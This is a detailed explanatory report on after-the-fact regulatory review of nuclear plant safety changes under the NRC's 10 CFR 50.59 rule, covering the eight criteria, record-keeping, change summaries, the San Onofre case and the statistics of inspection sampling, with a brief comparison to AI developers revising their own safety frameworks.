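# After-the-fact regulatory review of safety changes that firms approve themselves

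## What it means for a firm to approve its own safety changes

In after-the-fact regulatory review, a firm decides for itself that a change affecting safety needs no permission, makes the change, and keeps records that a regulator may check later. This suits industries in which a government licenses a complicated installation once and the installation then keeps changing for decades. A nuclear plant replaces pumps, rewrites operating procedures and reruns old calculations, and an aircraft manufacturer alters parts of a design already in production. Approving every change would take up much of a regulator's time with trivial ones, but without any review, a plant might bear little resemblance to the one the regulator licensed thirty years earlier.

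Firms usually need the regulator's approval before making some safety changes, but can make others without it if they judge that the rules allow them. The、latter are called self-approved changes. A firm's decision on whether a proposed change needs prior approval is its change determination. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, runs one of the oldest systems of this kind, under a rule that dates from 1962.

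### The decision under 10 CFR 50.59

People in the industry call the rule 10 CFR 50.59, short for section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Atomic Energy Act requires a plant's owner to seek a licence amendment for significant changes to the plant or its procedures, and the NRC uses section 50.59 to set out which changes count as significant. The NRC has wide discretion in defining the term, as it notes in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a package of rule changes it proposed in July 2026.

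Two documents form the baseline. The technical specifications, which are part of the licence, set limits and conditions for running the plant. The safety analysis report is the plant's official description and safety case. It covers the equipment, how operators run it, and the analyses showing that the plant would cope with a defined set of accidents.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016) describes the firm's procedure, which starts with an applicability review. Plant staff check whether the change would require new technical specifications. If it would, the firm needs a license amendment regardless of anything else. Staff also check whether a more specific regulation governs the change, and if one does, they follow that regulation instead.

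The next step is screening, a short first check of whether the change could adversely affect a safety function. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online text of the rule, defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an analysis demonstrating that the function will work. So a new assumption in a calculation can be a change, and so can a new response time for operators. Altering a part that the safety analysis report doesn't mention also counts if it could harm a function that the report does mention, according to the NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), a chapter of its inspection manual.

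The NRC's 1998 draft definition of a change covered any modification, addition or removal to the plant as the safety analysis report described it. According to the NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice announcing the present version of the rule, most of those who commented on the point wanted to be able to screen out changes that touched no design function. Some worried that even trivial additions would otherwise need a full evaluation. The final definition is narrower and includes the phrase about design functions. A change that "screens out" gets no fuller evaluation, but the firm must still document its reasons, in a level of detail that depends on how much the change matters for safety.

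In an example from the Inspector General, a plant's staff wanted to install a flood outlet device to reduce a flood hazard. They judged that 50.59 could apply because the device would affect equipment that the safety analysis report relies on to shut the reactor down safely. They prepared a modification package, screened it, and concluded that it needed no evaluation. NRC inspectors later read the screening records and agreed.

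For a change that does not screen out, the firm writes an evaluation, testing the change against eight criteria. The comparison throughout is with the accidents and malfunctions that the safety analysis report already covers. The firm must obtain an amendment if the change would do any one of these things:

1. raise the frequency of an accident by more than a minimal amount;
2. raise the likelihood of a malfunction in equipment important to safety by more than a minimal amount;
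3. worsen the consequences of an accident more than minimally;
4. worsen the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally;
5. make possible an accident of a different type;
6. make possible a malfunction with a different result;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel;
8. depart from a method of evaluation that the safety analysis report describes and that underlies the plant's design limits or safety analyses.

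The eighth criterion, which covers changes to methods of calculation, is the least intuitive. Suppose a containment building has a pressure limit of 60 units, and the existing calculation predicts a peak of 50 in the worst accident. If the firm adjusts one element of the calculation and gets 52, it may adopt the adjustment by itself, because the NRC manual counts a result closer to the limit as conservative. If it gets 45 instead, it needs an amendment unless the difference falls within the margin of error for that type of analysis. The lower result leaves more apparent room below the limit, which the firm could later use up with a physical change to the plant. The firm may replace the whole method without an amendment only if the NRC has already approved the new method for that use.

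"More than minimal" is the loosest phrase in the list. Before the 1999 revision, the trigger was whether the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased" at all, so the present wording gives firms more latitude and leaves more room for dispute. NRC staff told the Inspector General's auditors that the working guidance, which the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute wrote and the NRC endorsed, did not clearly define the phrase. One inspector with over ten years' experience had consulted the original rulemaking documents to find out what it meant. The NRC branch in charge of the process, however, thought the guidance was the best in existence.

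If a change meets none of the criteria, the firm may go ahead. If it meets any of them, the firm can apply for an amendment, redesign the change, or drop it. The NRC accepted in 1999 that a firm waiting for an amendment may install and test the modification at its own risk, provided that the installation and testing do not themselves need approval. The firm may not put the modification into use until the amendment is granted.

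Under another provision, a firm judging a new change treats the safety analysis report as already including the changes it has evaluated since the last update. Each self-approved change therefore becomes part of the baseline for the next one. A series of increases in accident frequency, each minimal relative to the baseline at the time, could in principle add up to more than a minimal increase, and the first criterion sets no limit on the total.

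### A test of who reviews the change

The eight criteria determine whether a change needs a license amendment, so a finding that it "needs no amendment" is not a finding that the change is safe. Until 1999, the rule called a change that needed approval an "unreviewed safety question". The NRC dropped the term that year because it led people to confuse a finding about safety with a finding about who had to review the change. According to the NRC, the evaluation is meant to identify changes that might affect the basis on which it licensed the plant, so that it can confirm their safety before the firm carries them out.

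Either finding can hold without the other. A firm that replaces a crude old calculation with a far more accurate one may improve its knowledge of the plant and still need an amendment under the eighth criterion. The NRC now cites this as a reason to relax that criterion, since the burden of an amendment can discourage firms from adopting better tools. A change can also pass all eight criteria and still be bad engineering, which the rule leaves the firm to detect.

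The separation is only partial, though. The criteria concern accident frequency, malfunctions and radiation barriers, which are all safety matters, and the NRC says the rule is intended to permit changes that maintain the level of safety documented in the safety analysis report. A firm that wrongly decides that it can approve a change itself denies the regulator the chance to review something that might be dangerous before it is put into effect.

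### How much firms decide alone

According to 2015 NRC staff estimates reported by the Inspector General, firms carried out about 475 screenings a year for each operating reactor unit, which led to about 5 evaluations. The national total was roughly 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year. Firms rarely applied for an amendment because of the 50.59 criteria alone, doing so about once per site every ten years.

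By these numbers, about 99 of every 100 screenings do not lead to an evaluation. Over a decade, a site with a single reactor would complete about 4,750 screenings and 50 evaluations, and send the NRC one resulting application for an amendment. The last figure understates how many amendments the NRC handles, because it excludes those that firms need for other reasons, chiefly changes to technical specifications.

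There are several possible reasons for the small number of applications. Most changes to a power plant are probably minor. Engineers who know the criteria can also design a change to stay within them, which saves the firm an application and may improve safety. Some firms may also judge their own proposals leniently. Any of these could produce the same counts, which are staff estimates in round numbers and more than ten years old. Someone has to read a determination to tell whether it was well judged or lenient. Reviewers would need to look at the changes that firms screened out, because a firm that wrongly screens out a change never applies the eight criteria to it.

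### Four ways to divide the decision

Letting a firm approve its own safety changes is one of four common arrangements, which differ in who approves a change and when the regulator sees it.

| Arrangement | Who decides | When the regulator looks | A simple change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The regulator | Before the change, every time | A nuclear plant wants to keep running with a backup generator out of service for longer than its technical specifications allow |
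| Notice and waiting period | The firm, unless the regulator objects in time | Before the change, if it chooses to | A nuclear plant wants to weaken a commitment in its quality assurance programme |
| Self-determination with later review | The firm | Afterwards, for some changes | A nuclear plant installs the flood outlet device |
| Delegated approval | The firm's own staff, acting for the regulator | Mostly by supervising the people who approve | An aircraft manufacturer reshapes a cabin bracket, and an authorised employee approves the new design |

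The quality assurance case comes from a neighbouring NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.54(a). A firm that wants to reduce its quality assurance commitments must submit the change to the NRC. The change counts as accepted when the NRC accepts it by letter or when 60 days have passed, whichever comes first. The NRC can therefore concentrate on the submissions that worry it, but it has to notice them before the deadline.

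An employee of the firm signs the paper in both self-determination and delegated approval, but the two are legally quite different. An engineer at a nuclear plant who decides that a change doesn't need the regulator's approval acts for the plant, and the only record is of the firm's reasons for thinking that no approval was needed. In delegated approval, the employee acts for the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, authorises certain people at manufacturers to issue approvals on its behalf, and it can take that authority away. The difficulty is that the company that wants the approval also pays the person who gives it.

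One regulator can use several of these at once, and it can move a kind of change from one to another. Two provisions of the NRC's 2026 proposal would move changes in this way. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) lists both among the proposal's 17 main provisions. The first would let a firm meet the first two criteria with numbers from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often a plant would suffer core damage or a large early release of radioactivity. A small enough rise in both frequencies would count as no more than minimal, provided that the plant kept its safety margins and layers of backup protection. The model would have to cover the change fully, and the NRC would have to have accepted it in an earlier application.

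The other proposal concerns the eighth criterion. A firm with an NRC-approved programme for checking its computer models could change its evaluation methods without an amendment, provided it kept to the terms of that programme. The NRC describes this as a shift from examining each model to examining how a firm establishes that its models are credible. Comments closed on August 31, 2026. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when a different measure became the first major change to reactor rules to be finalised under the executive order behind both (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*). For some newer plant designs, the NRC (2026) has already endorsed a risk-based alternative to the eight criteria.

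### What the regulator has left afterwards

The regulator's later review of changes that firms approve themselves has four elements. The firm keeps a written record of each change and of why it concluded that the change needed no amendment. At set intervals, it files a periodic change summary that briefly describes the changes and summarises the evaluation of each. Inspectors take an inspection sample, a subset of the firm's determinations that they read in full. If they conclude that the firm should have asked the regulator first, the regulator can take enforcement action.

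Developers of artificial intelligence make similar decisions with much less regulation. An AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A framework typically lists dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help in making a biological weapon, and sets out how the company will test for them and what safeguards it will use if a model has them.

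The company that wrote the framework can also revise it, and all three of these companies have done so. A revision may fix a test that never measured what its designers intended, or it may raise the threshold for a safeguard just before the release of a model that would have crossed the old one. Both resemble a nuclear plant's self-approved changes, except that no regulator granted a licence based on the original framework, and no criteria like the eight used for nuclear plants identify which revisions need outside consent. Some laws now require developers to publish their frameworks and any changes, so outsiders can read them. Whether a review after the fact would catch a bad revision, and who should conduct it, depends a good deal on how the four elements have worked in industries that already rely on them.

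## Written records and periodic change summaries

When a firm approves its own change to a nuclear plant, paragraph (d) of 10 CFR 50.59 requires it to record why it thought it needed no license amendment and to keep that record on file. At least every two years, the firm must also send the NRC a short account of some of these decisions. Most of the evidence therefore stays at the plant. Paragraph (d) is only a few sentences long and leaves much to the judgement of firms and NRC staff.

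### What the firm has to write down

Under the rule's text in eCFR, a firm must keep records of changes to the plant and its procedures, and of its tests and experiments. Each record must include a written evaluation that gives "the bases for the determination" that the firm needed no amendment. A form with "no" beside each of the eight criteria would presumably fall short because it would give no reasons for those answers. If the firm installs a new type of valve, for example, the evaluation must explain why the new valve is hardly more likely to stick than the old one.

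*Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) quotes the industry's working guidance that engineers should document their judgement and logic as far as practicable, in proportion to the safety significance and complexity of the change. Dapas, Dean and Tracy were senior NRC managers reviewing the agency's conduct after a leak at San Onofre, a Californian plant that had recently replaced its steam generators. By their account, documentation is the only part of the 50.59 process that depends on how large or complex a replacement is. A firm that replaces a whole steam generator applies the same eight criteria as a firm that replaces a valve, but it should keep a much longer written record.

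The firm must keep the record of a physical change until its licence ends, and renewing the licence extends that period. If a plant is licensed for 40 years and then renewed for 20, the firm must still be able to produce its reasons for a first-year change in the sixtieth year. The NRC's July 2026 proposal would allow renewals of up to 40 years, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, so firms may have to keep some records for 80 years.

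The firm has to keep records of procedure changes, and of tests and experiments, for only five years. That seems short, since the procedures include the actions and response times that the safety analysis assumes of operators. A plant can also use a procedure for decades after lawfully discarding the record of why it was adopted.

The paragraph covers changes made under the rule and doesn't mention changes that screen out. Dapas and colleagues explain that firms use the rule's definitions, including its definition of a change, as their screening criteria. A modification that affects no design function is therefore not a "change" under the rule, and on a literal reading the firm doesn't have to write an evaluation for it. In practice firms do keep a record of screen-outs, which the NRC Office of the Inspector General treats as compulsory, but the record is only a justification for not doing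 the evaluation.

For the flood outlet device described earlier, which the plant screened out, a useful screening record would name the shutdown equipment at risk from flooding, identify the function that the safety analysis report relies on, and explain why the device could not impair that function. A careful reader would also want to know whether water could come in through the device, and whether the equipment would be any worse off than before if the outlet jammed, because showing that the device lets water out does not answer either question. With these answers in the record, an inspector who has never seen the device can check the decision without visiting the plant.

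NRC inspectors read the screening records in that case. But the plant had written no evaluation, so it had none to summarise in its next filing to the NRC. If the inspectors had picked other records, the NRC could easily have missed a change affecting the equipment that shuts the reactor down in a flood.

### Right decisions with bad records, and the reverse

The rule treats making the right decision and documenting the decision well as separate obligations, and a firm can meet either one without meeting the other.

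Suppose an engineer correctly works out that a new pump meets none of the eight criteria, and the plant installs it without writing anything down. The change needed no amendment, so the firm did not need the NRC's consent, but it still broke the rule because it kept no written evaluation. Without that record, anyone who comes later, including the next engineer who wants to modify the pump, must redo the analysis to find out whether the first engineer judged soundly or made a lucky guess.

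A milder real case occurred at San Onofre, where the plant's owner, Southern California Edison, installed new steam generators in 2010 and 2011. For one analysis, its engineers replaced the computer code ANSYS with another, ABAQUS. Their written evaluation treated this as an adjustment to one element of the existing method. NRC inspectors concluded that it was a change to a different method, so the firm should have asked whether the NRC had approved ABAQUS for that use. Dapas and colleagues report that the NRC recorded a minor violation of paragraph (d) for an inadequate written evaluation. The violation was minor because there was no reasonable likelihood that the change would have needed approval.

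Even NRC staff had disagreed about whether the firm was wrong, though the agency's specialists on the rule later agreed that it was. The inspectors could spot the error only because the firm had written down its reasoning. A file with less of that reasoning would have been a worse breach, but harder to criticise in detail.

In the reverse case, the firm makes a wrong decision and records it in full. It has met its record-keeping duty but made a change that needed an amendment. The record lets a reader go to the relevant criterion and see where the argument fails, without reconstructing the whole project.

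That works only when the error is in something the record covers. Under the industry guidance, the firm first uses ordinary engineering review to determine that a change is safe and effective, and only then applies the 50.59 criteria. A design mistake, like the one that damaged San Onofre's steam generators, can therefore go unnoticed in an otherwise complete evaluation. Omissions are also hard to see. The Inspector General found that the steam generator replacement had changed at least 14 methods of evaluation listed in San Onofre's safety analysis report, none of which the firm's screening mentioned. Nothing in the screening record indicated that they were missing, so a reviewer could find the omissions only by comparing the record with the methods listed in the report.

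A record written after the change is harder to classify. The firm must obtain any necessary amendment before it implements a change, so it must determine beforehand whether it needs one, but paragraph (d) sets no deadline for writing up that determination. A plant might install a part on Monday and have an engineer write the evaluation on Friday. If the part meets none of the criteria, the plant has run for four days on an assumption that turned out to be right. But if the part meets one, the firm is already in breach, and the engineer, knowing this, has a strong incentive to conclude that no amendment was needed.

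A record written after the work began can still show that a change needed no approval, because the validity of the engineering argument doesn't depend on when it was written. But it is poor evidence that anyone considered whether approval was needed before starting the work. The date of the evaluation therefore matters nearly as much as the argument for a reviewer checking whether the firm's process works.

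### What the firm sends to the NRC

The firm must file a change summary, which also covers its tests and experiments, at least every 24 months. If the plant has a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, the firm must file at least every six months from when it applies for the licence until the NRC finds that the completed plant meets its acceptance criteria.

The NRC's public document library contains one such filing, *10CFR50.59 Annual Rept of Changes,Tests & Experiments* (released there in 2024), which covers changes made since October 1997. The catalogue lists a summary of changes to the facility, with a brief description of each change and a summary of its safety evaluation. This wording is almost identical to the rule's requirement.

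In the previous section's example, an adjusted containment calculation raised the predicted peak pressure from 50 units to 52. A summary of this change might state that the firm revised an assumption about heat loss, that the predicted peak rose to 52, and that the firm needed no amendment because a result closer to the limit counts as conservative. A reader would learn what had changed and the main reason for thinking it permissible, but could not check the calculation or find out why the firm had revised the assumption.

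The summary is one of four documents that a reviewer might use:

| Document | What it covers | Who holds it | Who reads it at the NRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening record | Why a change needs no evaluation | The firm | Inspectors, if they select it |
| Written evaluation | The change tested against the eight criteria | The firm | Inspectors, if they select it |
| Periodic change summary | A short account of each evaluation | The NRC | Headquarters, under a practice due to end in October 2016 |
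| Update to the safety analysis report | The plant as it now stands | The NRC | Headquarters, with a 90-day target at the time of the San Onofre review |

The rule requires a summary of each evaluation, so the filings omit changes that the firm screened out, which have no evaluation. The Inspector General also describes the filings as summaries of evaluations. By the staff estimates given earlier, about 5 determinations in 480, or 1 per cent, therefore reach the regulator's files. A two-year filing for a single reactor would have around ten entries and would leave out some 940 screened-out changes.

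Listing only the ten changes that the firm thought might adversely affect a safety function makes them easier to find than in a list of all 950. But the filing also omits any change that the firm wrongly screened out, so the summary is least informative about the mistakes that a regulator would most like to find.

The summaries also arrive late. A firm that reports every 24 months may have been operating with a change for almost two years before the NRC receives the summary. If NRC staff then take the full 90 days they allowed themselves for the accompanying safety analysis report, the change could be more than two years old when they read about it. They could notice a pattern or ask for the full evaluation, but they would be too late to prevent the change.

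### How NRC headquarters read the filings

Until 2016, responsibility for reviewing the change summaries lay with the NRC's project managers, the headquarters staff who handle licensing for particular plants. Under their procedures, they were to consider the summaries while reviewing the firm's update to its safety analysis report, which is also due every two years. Reading the two together is useful because the update describes the plant as it now is, and the summary lists the changes that the firm evaluated. If a description in the update had changed and no evaluation accounted for it, a project manager could ask whether the firm had obtained an amendment, screened the change out, or overlooked the rule.

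The Inspector General examined the NRC's oversight of San Onofre in *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), after members of Congress and public interest groups questioned how the owner could replace components as large as steam generators without first asking the NRC. Dapas and colleagues report the finding that NRC project managers did not always review safety analysis report updates within the 90 days that internal procedures allowed, or consider the change summaries when they did. San Onofre submitted the required six updates over ten years, but NRC staff documented reviews of only two, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*.

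These findings concern a single plant, and a review may have happened without being documented. Still, the Inspector General concluded more generally that the NRC did not consistently use one of its primary means of checking whether firms keep their licensing documents current.

The NRC first tried to improve the two reviews. In March 2015, Dapas and colleagues reported that staff had set up a working group to write comprehensive guidance for both. The NRC would revise its procedures to specify how deeply, how often and how promptly project managers should read the filings, and would train them to do it.

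Less than eleven months later, in *Recommendations Resulting from the Integrated Prioritization and Re-baselining of Agency Activities*, senior managers McCree and Wylie (2016) asked the commissioners to approve dropping, postponing or scaling back 151 activities, which would save about $17.9 million in contracts and 187 full-time posts. The steering committee they chaired had concluded that no item would have more than a minimal adverse impact on the agency's mission, values or principles. This is very close to the test that firms apply to their own changes under 50.59. The committee also expected no unanticipated cumulative effects from making all the cuts together.

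As a result of this exercise, the commissioners approved a staff recommendation that headquarters stop reviewing the summaries from October 2016. They did not change the rule, so firms still had to file them. The Inspector General's auditors, who were examining 50.59 oversight that spring, found some confusion about what would happen next. Headquarters staff told them that the regional offices would take over the reviews, but regional staff had heard nothing official. Managers in the reactor office then said that nobody at the agency would review the summaries, because inspections would provide adequate oversight.

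The auditors treated this as a failure of communication and did not recommend that anyone resume the reviews. The managers' reasoning also has some merit. An inspector at a plant can read the evaluation itself and the screening records that never reach headquarters, which are far better material than the one-paragraph summary a project manager gets, so inspection would be the better one to keep if the NRC could do only one kind of review.

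But the saving was probably small. At five evaluations a year each, about a hundred reactors would produce roughly 500 summaries. One person spending half an hour on each could read them all in about 250 hours, much less than a working year. Comparing the summaries with the safety analysis reports was more useful and would take considerably longer, but project managers had often neglected it, so the NRC may have given up less in practice than its procedures suggest.

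### Whether a filing that nobody reviews is worth having

If the regulator has decided not to read the summaries routinely, firms should arguably stop writing them. Firms already have the full evaluations on file, so summarizing them for the agency adds paperwork and may not improve safety.

The strongest reason to keep the filing is probably public access. When a firm applies for a licence amendment, the NRC publishes a notice and members of the public can request a hearing. A self-approved change involves neither, and the full record stays with the firm. The periodic summary may be the only document from which a local resident, a journalist or a rival engineer could learn of the change. It would be too late to object beforehand, but they could still ask the NRC to look into it. It is unclear how many people have used the summaries this way. The San Onofre steam generator replacement drew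 wide public interest only after a tube leaked.

An inspector preparing for a visit can also use the filing as an index, looking through the last few summaries to note which evaluations to ask for. This is convenient but hardly essential, because inspectors can examine the firm's evaluation packages at the plant. The filing does not help with changes that the firm screened out.

A third benefit is that engineers may take more care over reasons that will go on the public record under the firm's name. This is plausible, but the NRC's reviews of San Onofre and of its wider oversight did not measure it, and the effect presumably weakens once everyone in the industry knows that headquarters has stopped reading the summaries. Even an unread summary records the firm's explanation at a known date, which makes it awkward for the firm to give a different one after an accident. A false or incomplete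 summary can also get the firm into trouble independently of the change, since the Inspector General lists failure to give the NRC complete and accurate information among the breaches that can lead to formal enforcement.

To provide these benefits, a firm writes about ten short summaries every two years for each reactor, condensed from evaluations it had to write anyway. Public access alone justifies that small amount of work. The greater danger is that people will mistake the filing for a review. An outsider who learns that firms must report their self-approved changes to the NRC will naturally assume that someone there reads the reports. Even some of the NRC's headquarters staff assumed in 2016 that the regions were about to read them.

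### Proposals to change the duty in 2026

As of July 2026, the rule still required firms to file change summaries. That month the NRC proposed a large package of reactor rule changes. The two changes listed for 50.59 concern risk calculations and methods of evaluation, not records or summaries. The package would reduce some record-keeping after a plant renews its licence, but under a different part of the regulations.

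The proposal could nevertheless make the summaries more important, because more firms could adopt new calculation methods without an amendment. The regulator would first learn of a new method from an inspector or from the periodic summary, up to two years after the firm began using it. If headquarters still does not read the summaries, the regulator would learn of the method only through an inspector.

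A decision on the package may come soon. A schedule compiled by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists December 29, 2026 as the planned publication date for the final rule, but the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters in July that the commissioners would review it around the end of the year or early in the next.

A second proposal, from September, might affect the duty directly. It aims to "reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping burden" and to update the requirements for reporting non-emergency events, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). The article's list of main aims doesn't mention the 50.59 summary, but a biennial report that headquarters decided ten years ago to stop reviewing would be an obvious candidate for removal. The arguments for keeping it depend mostly on people outside the agency. The comment period ran until November 9, 2026,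 according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*.

### When the safety analysis report is out of date

All of these documents depend on the safety analysis report, which is the baseline for the eight criteria. If the report is inaccurate, an engineer can apply every criterion correctly and still get the wrong answer.

Suppose a cooling pump must deliver at least 88 units of water in an accident, and the safety analysis report gives its capacity as 100. An earlier modification reduced the actual capacity to 92, but nobody updated the report. An engineer now proposes diverting 6 units to another system. The engineer would calculate from the report that 94 units remain, which is above the minimum, but the pump could actually deliver only 86. The written evaluation would look reasonable, and an inspector who checked it against the same report would probably agree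 with it.

An outdated report can also make firms too cautious, for instance if it omits a bigger pump that the plant has installed. That wastes money on unnecessary amendments but is much less worrying.

The rule partly solves this problem by counting changes evaluated since the last update as part of the report. The engineer with the pump should therefore check both the report and the file of recent evaluations. But if the firm fails to add one of those changes to the report at the next update, the correct description will exist only in an old record that a later engineer has no particular reason to open. If the change was to a procedure, the firm may discard that record after five years.

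According to World Nuclear News, inspections before the Inspector General's inquiry had found that San Onofre's report omitted many changes made to the steam generators over 25 years. Dapas and colleagues found that the report also gave little detail about the design characteristics, functions and acceptance criteria of the components inside the steam generators. They attribute this to manufacturers setting their own design criteria and generally treating them as proprietary.

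Thin descriptions and missing updates weaken the rule in slightly different ways. If the report never described a component in detail, an engineer who replaces it has little to compare the new one with, and fewer differences will appear to affect anything in the report. Thin descriptions especially weaken the criterion on methods of evaluation, because it covers only the methods that the report describes. A firm with a vague report can therefore approve more of its own changes than a firm with a precise one, whether or not it intended this.

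Sources disagree about how much the state of the safety analysis report contributed to San Onofre's troubles. Dapas and colleagues regard the problems with the 50.59 process, including those the Inspector General identified, as tangential to the technical cause of the leak. The cause was a design error that nobody had recognised, so updates to the report could not have included it. But World Nuclear News reports that a former deputy administrator in the NRC's regional office told the Inspector General that the plant should have applied for an amendment, and that the NRC would not have approved the design as it stood.

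In 2015 the NRC again planned to improve how headquarters reviewed the updates. New guidance would help project managers check that an update had the appropriate level of detail and properly described the replacement steam generators. With good guidance, they can notice a description that is vague or hasn't changed since a major replacement. But they will miss an error about the pump in a precise, internally consistent update, because finding it requires comparing the report with the equipment in the plant.

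## How inspectors sample a firm's determinations

Since NRC headquarters stopped reading the change summaries, the agency has depended on inspectors to notice when a firm wrongly concludes that it needs no licence amendment. Inspectors read a small sample of the firm's applicability reviews, screenings and evaluations in full. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices do most of this work, with advice from the resident inspectors stationed at each plant.

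### Choosing what to read

In 2006, regional inspectors reviewed firms' determinations every two years. The NRC's *Evaluations of Changes, Tests, or Experiments* (2006) required them to read at least 18 at a site with two reactors: 6 full evaluations and 12 decisions made without a full evaluation, mostly screenings. They had 30 to 41 hours for this. The sample therefore always included some of the screened-out changes that never appear in a firm's change summary.

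Two years later the NRC merged this inspection with one covering physical modifications to the plant, and scheduled the combined inspection every three years. The NRC's *Evaluations of Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2016), a revision that took effect in January 2017, separated them again. Inspectors now had to read at least 18 evaluations, screenings or applicability determinations every three years, and could read up to 37, which the NRC estimated would take 86 to 106 hours. The NRC still suggested a mixture of 6 to 12 evaluations and 12 to 25 of the other, shorter documents, but any 18 would complete the inspection. Someone at the NRC formally objected to the revision, but the agency issued it without further changes.

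Inspectors used their judgement to choose which determinations to review, giving priority to changes that were complex or mattered most for safety and risk. The firm supplied a list of its determinations since the last visit, and the resident inspectors and the plant's project manager at headquarters recommended some to review. Inspectors could rarely tell from a title on the list how complicated a change was, so the NRC advised them to request the documents for more changes than they needed and discard the simple ones before the visit. It also advised them to consider temporary modifications and changes connected with degraded equipment.

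The 2006 procedure gives examples of changes worth sampling. In one, a plant runs a test that cuts off the normal water source to its emergency service water pumps. In another, a valve that seals the containment building takes longer to close than the safety analysis assumed.

### What inspectors check

For a full evaluation, the inspector decides whether the firm was right that it could make the change without an amendment. For a change that the firm screened out, the inspector decides whether the firm was right to skip the evaluation. In both cases the inspector checks that the firm has resolved any safety issues the change raised. Inspectors also look at whether the firm finds its own mistakes in applying 50.59 and logs them in its corrective action programme, the system it uses to track and fix problems.

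Under a later NRC procedure, *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection (CETI)*, inspectors also check whether the firm applied for an amendment if the change affected its technical specifications, and whether it updated the safety analysis report. They check the update by comparing the new text with the previous revision. Headquarters project managers were supposed to make a similar comparison but often didn't.

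In another part of the same inspection, inspectors select important components and compare their test results with the figures in the design calculations. This comparison could expose an error like the overstated pump capacity in the earlier example.

### Findings per sample

The NRC's *Inspection Procedure Assessment Summary and Outline of Proposed Changes* (2019) reviews five years of inspection results. Inspectors recorded 94 findings from 3,376 samples, or 2.8 per 100.

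| Year | Samples | Findings | Findings per 100 samples | Hours per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 797 | 22 | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| 2014 | 658 | 11 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| 2015 | 680 | 29 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| 2016 | 780 | 26 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| 2017 | 461 | 6 | 1.3 | 4.4 |

All 94 fell in the lowest grade of seriousness that the NRC records. The share of determinations that firms get wrong may differ from 2.8 per cent. Until 2017 the samples included plant modifications, so a finding might concern poor testing of a new valve rather than whether the firm needed an amendment. Inspectors can also consider an error in a determination too minor to count as a finding. They picked the samples by judgement, so the results may not be typical of the determinations they didn't sample.

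In 2017, inspectors made 6 findings from 461 samples. At the average rate of the previous four years, they would have made about 14. Representatives of the regional offices blamed the drop on the 2016 revision, which had cut the inspection from two weeks to one, and said that one week was too short to do it effectively. But the revision also removed modifications from the samples, and most of the earlier findings may have come from those.

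The regional figures give the inspectors' explanation some support. Region II spent the most time on each sample in 2017, 5.9 hours, and still had 4.2 findings per 100 samples. The published rates imply that it made four of that year's six findings. Region I spent the least time, 3.4 hours, and found nothing, although it had usually found little before. Four findings are too few to confirm the explanation. The NRC's reviewer relayed the regions' request that any redesigned inspection leave enough time for 50.59 decisions.

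### What a sample of 18 can detect

Firms make about 480 determinations a year for each reactor, according to the staff estimates given earlier. A firm therefore makes about 2,880 in three years at a site with two reactors, and a sample of 18 covers about 0.6 per cent of them.

Suppose that a share *p* of the determinations are wrong and an inspector reads *n* of them, chosen at random. Each one has a probability of 1 − *p* of being right, so the probability that all of them are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of catching at least one wrong determination is therefore:

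P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of a site's determinations are wrong, an inspector who reads 18 of them has a 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or about 17 per cent, chance of finding at least one that is wrong. The inspector would find nothing wrong at about five sites out of six, even though each site had made about 29 wrong determinations. The table gives the chance for other sample sizes and error rates.

| Determinations read | 1% wrong | 5% wrong | 10% wrong |
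|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 7 | 7% | 30% | 52% |
| 18 | 17% | 60% | 85% |
| 37 | 31% | 85% | 98% |
| 299 | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

A random sample of 18 determinations is likely to include at least one error if the firm gets a tenth of them wrong, but it may well miss the occasional mistakes of a mostly careful firm.

If 1 per cent of determinations are wrong, an inspector would have to read 299 to be 95 per cent sure of catching at least one error (*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, rounded up). That formula assumes an unlimited supply of determinations. When sampling from only 2,880 without repeats, about 280 would be enough. Reading them at five hours each would take 1,400 hours. The NRC's entire routine inspection programme, which covered everything from fire protection to security, took about 2,000 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site, so the agency was never likely to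 read that many.

These figures also assume that inspectors recognise every wrong determination they read. If they recognise only half, the 17 per cent falls to about 9 per cent. The assumption is generous, given that in 2009 inspectors looked at San Onofre's paperwork for its new steam generators and did not challenge it.

Inspectors are much more likely to find a wrong determination across the industry as a whole than at any one plant. If they had chosen all 461 of their samples in 2017 at random, and 1 per cent of determinations were wrong, they would have had a 99 per cent chance of reading at least one wrong one. With random sampling on this scale, the NRC could learn a fair amount about how firms in general apply the rule, but little about any one plant.

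### Random samples and samples chosen by risk

Inspectors can improve their chances of finding errors by concentrating on full evaluations. A two-reactor site writes only about 30 evaluations in three years, so an inspector who reads 6 covers a fifth of them, and one who uses the whole sample of 18 on evaluations covers 60 per cent. Full evaluations deal with changes that the firm itself thought might adversely affect a safety function, so an error in one probably matters more than an error in an average screening.

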